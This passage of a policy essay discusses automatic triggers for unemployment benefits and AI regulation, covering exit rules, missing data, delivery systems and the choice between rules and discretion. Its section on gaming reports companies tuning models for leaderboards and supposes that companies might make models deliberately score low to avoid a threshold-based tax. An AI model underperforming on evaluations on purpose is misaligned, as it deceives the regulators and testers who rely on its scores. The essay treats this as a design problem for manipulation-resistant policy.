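Late data also delay the end of a policy. If unemployment benefits run four months too long in a recovery, the government spends more than it needed to, but if they stop because of a brief dip in unemployment, people lose their income and agencies may have to restart the program. Stopping too early is usually worse, so the rule for ending benefits should be stricter than the rule for starting them.

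A program could, for example, start benefits when the three-month average unemployment rate reaches 6.5 percent and end them only after the average has stayed below 5.5 percent for six months. If the average moved between 6.3 and 6.7 percent, benefits would continue, whereas a program with a single threshold of 6.5 percent would repeatedly start and stop them. Benefits would also continue if unemployment remained at 8 percent for years, but the look-back in the existing program would end them.

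The rule also has to cover people who are partway through their benefits when the program ends. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues describe someone who has collected 6 of 26 extra weeks when unemployment drops below the threshold. In a "hard landing" that person loses the other 20 weeks, while in a "soft landing" they keep some or all. Congress has made much harsher cuts, as in January 2014, when the maximum extension fell from 67 weeks to none. If a rule had removed 13 weeks immediately and up to 13 more every three months, the same reduction would have taken 15 months.

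Ending a policy slowly also makes each false alarm more expensive. If the delay doubled the cost of a needless policy from $1 billion to $2 billion, and the benefit of a needed one stayed at $4 billion, the probability that the policy is needed would have to be at least 33 percent to justify acting, up from 20 percent. This matters more for a restriction on AI companies than for extended benefits, which few people use when jobs are easy to find. A restriction could start just as quickly but lapse after 60 days unless a second indicator confirmed the need for it.

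Sometimes a policy should end because conditions have worsened. Anthropic expects to phase out some of its measures for 5 and 10 percent unemployment if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor. A rule that ends such a measure only when unemployment falls would keep it in place indefinitely.

### When a figure is missing

The US has no official unemployment rate for October 2025 because of that year's government shutdown. A law can prepare for such gaps by listing substitutes in order of preference. If one month of a three-month average is missing, the rule could average the other two, so readings of 5.4 and 5.8 percent on either side of the gap would give 5.6 percent. If the latest month is missing, the rule could use unemployment claims, which states count every week, but the law would have to set a separate threshold for claims.

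If the substitutes are missing too, the law needs a default, which should depend on the same costs and benefits as the trigger. A program that is already paying benefits should continue, because a gap in the data doesn't show that people have found work. An expensive new restriction should normally not take effect.

The default for missing figures also affects whether anyone has a reason to stop publishing the data. If the tax can't start without a figure, a government that opposes it could block it by cancelling the survey instead of repealing the law. The law could remove that incentive by starting the tax at a low rate if no figure appears for three months.

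Definitions also change, as when the Census Bureau reworded its question about AI use. The statistical agency could publish both the old and new versions for a year so that officials could convert the threshold. Mehta proposes reviewing the format of AI companies' safety reports at least once a year and allowing emergency revisions when a new kind of risk appears.

### Building the delivery system first

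A faster delivery system lets lawmakers set a higher threshold. In the example of a policy meant to take effect at 8.5 percent unemployment, cutting the delay from four months to two raises the threshold from 7.3 to 7.9 percent. The threshold then has to allow for only two months of rising unemployment, and the policy won't be triggered in a downturn that peaks at 7.5 percent.

Anthropic lists delivery systems as one of three foundations of its framework, along with measurement and a government unit that tracks AI's effects. Up-to-date state computers could process claims faster, change benefit levels quickly and check for people claiming in several states. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) finds that neither permanent US systems, such as education and training, nor those that respond to emergencies work adequately now.

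Training takes longer to expand than payments because it requires teachers, places and employers with jobs to fill. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* examined six bills from 2025 and 2026 and questioned whether their pilots, grants and tax credits could grow quickly enough if AI's effects arrived faster than those of earlier technologies. A pilot that trains 500 people can test the course without showing whether a state can enroll 50,000. A state could test each step of a program at full scale, for example by sending $1 to everyone on its benefit rolls once a year.

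### Gaming and control of the numbers

Once a number can trigger a tax or a restriction, the people it affects have a reason to influence it. Companies already try to influence benchmark results to look good. Sarma and colleagues recount that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard, and that this version differed substantially from the one it released. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. This arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. If high scores triggered a tax, companies might instead want their models to do badly.

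The incentive to score lower is strongest when a small change in the score has a large effect. Suppose a company owes a tax of $1 billion a year once its model completes 25 percent of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index. A model that completes 60 projects reaches the threshold, so failing one of them would save the company $1 billion a year. If the tax instead rose by $40 million for each percentage point, failing one project would save about $17 million. Mehta avoids relying only on abrupt thresholds for this reason.

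Independent testing also helps if the testers have enough access. Mehta would multiply the hours that experts spend testing a model by one factor for their independence and another for their access, so a company would gain little credit for inviting outsiders but giving them little access. For example, if the access factor were 1.0 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for access only to its answers, 1,000 hours of testing by fully independent experts who saw only the answers would count as 200.

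Some indicators are much harder to manipulate than others. No single company can noticeably change the national unemployment rate, though a government can pressure the agency that publishes it, as the dismissal of the labor statistics commissioner in 2025 showed. Employers' reports of AI layoffs are the easiest to distort, since each employer controls its answer. Combining indicators protects against manipulation only if the rule suits the kind of manipulation expected. A company that wants to avoid a tax has to suppress only one of two indicators if the rule requires both to trigger the tax, but has to suppress both if either is enough.

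### Rules or discretion

The alternative to a trigger is to leave the decision to a legislature or an expert body when the time comes. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that were expected to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They conclude that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that the right response depends on context. They would use indicators to prompt a reassessment, for example when AI can complete software projects that take several weeks, or when it automates more than half of AI research.

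One reply is that no law required a response to those milestones, so the lack of action afterwards may show that governments rarely respond unless required to. The point about context is stronger, particularly for security policy, because a test can show that a model finds software flaws but not whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

Congress has also done better than its reputation for slowness suggests. In the simulations by Chodorow-Reich and colleagues, jobs were scarcer, on average, when people received Congress's improvised extensions of unemployment benefits than when they would have received benefits under automatic rules of similar cost. This suggests good targeting over the whole period, but it is weaker evidence about how people fared while they waited. Emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012. Jonathan Gruber, one of the three economists, said in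 MIT Economics' *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance* that this kind of uncertainty is "costly to people". Automatic rules would cost little more, because Congress extends benefits anyway. Congress is also used to extending benefits, and it has no comparable record with taxes on AI.

An expert body could act faster than Congress and use information that no formula includes. But it would depend on AI companies for much of that information, and voters couldn't remove its members. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that the people who lose their jobs should take part in negotiating any lasting settlement. A legislature that debates a trigger in advance gives them that chance, although many won't yet know their jobs are at risk.

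In practice the two approaches overlap. Orphanides notes that Taylor said he wanted rules to make up 80 percent of the decision. The economist William Poole, whom Orphanides and Wieland quote, accepted departures from a rule if evidence justified them. Mehta adapts a similar arrangement, called "guided discretion", from bank regulation. Officials would publish an index of how fast AI capability is growing and have to respond to it publicly, but they would make the final decision.

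For urgent policies, a law could go further and have the policy start automatically once the trigger is met, unless officials block it within, for example, 14 days and publish their reasons. Under ordinary discretion, the policy would not start if officials did nothing. Liu also wants governments to be able to revise thresholds as they learn from pilots. To keep opponents from raising a threshold just before it is reached, the law could delay any change by a year.
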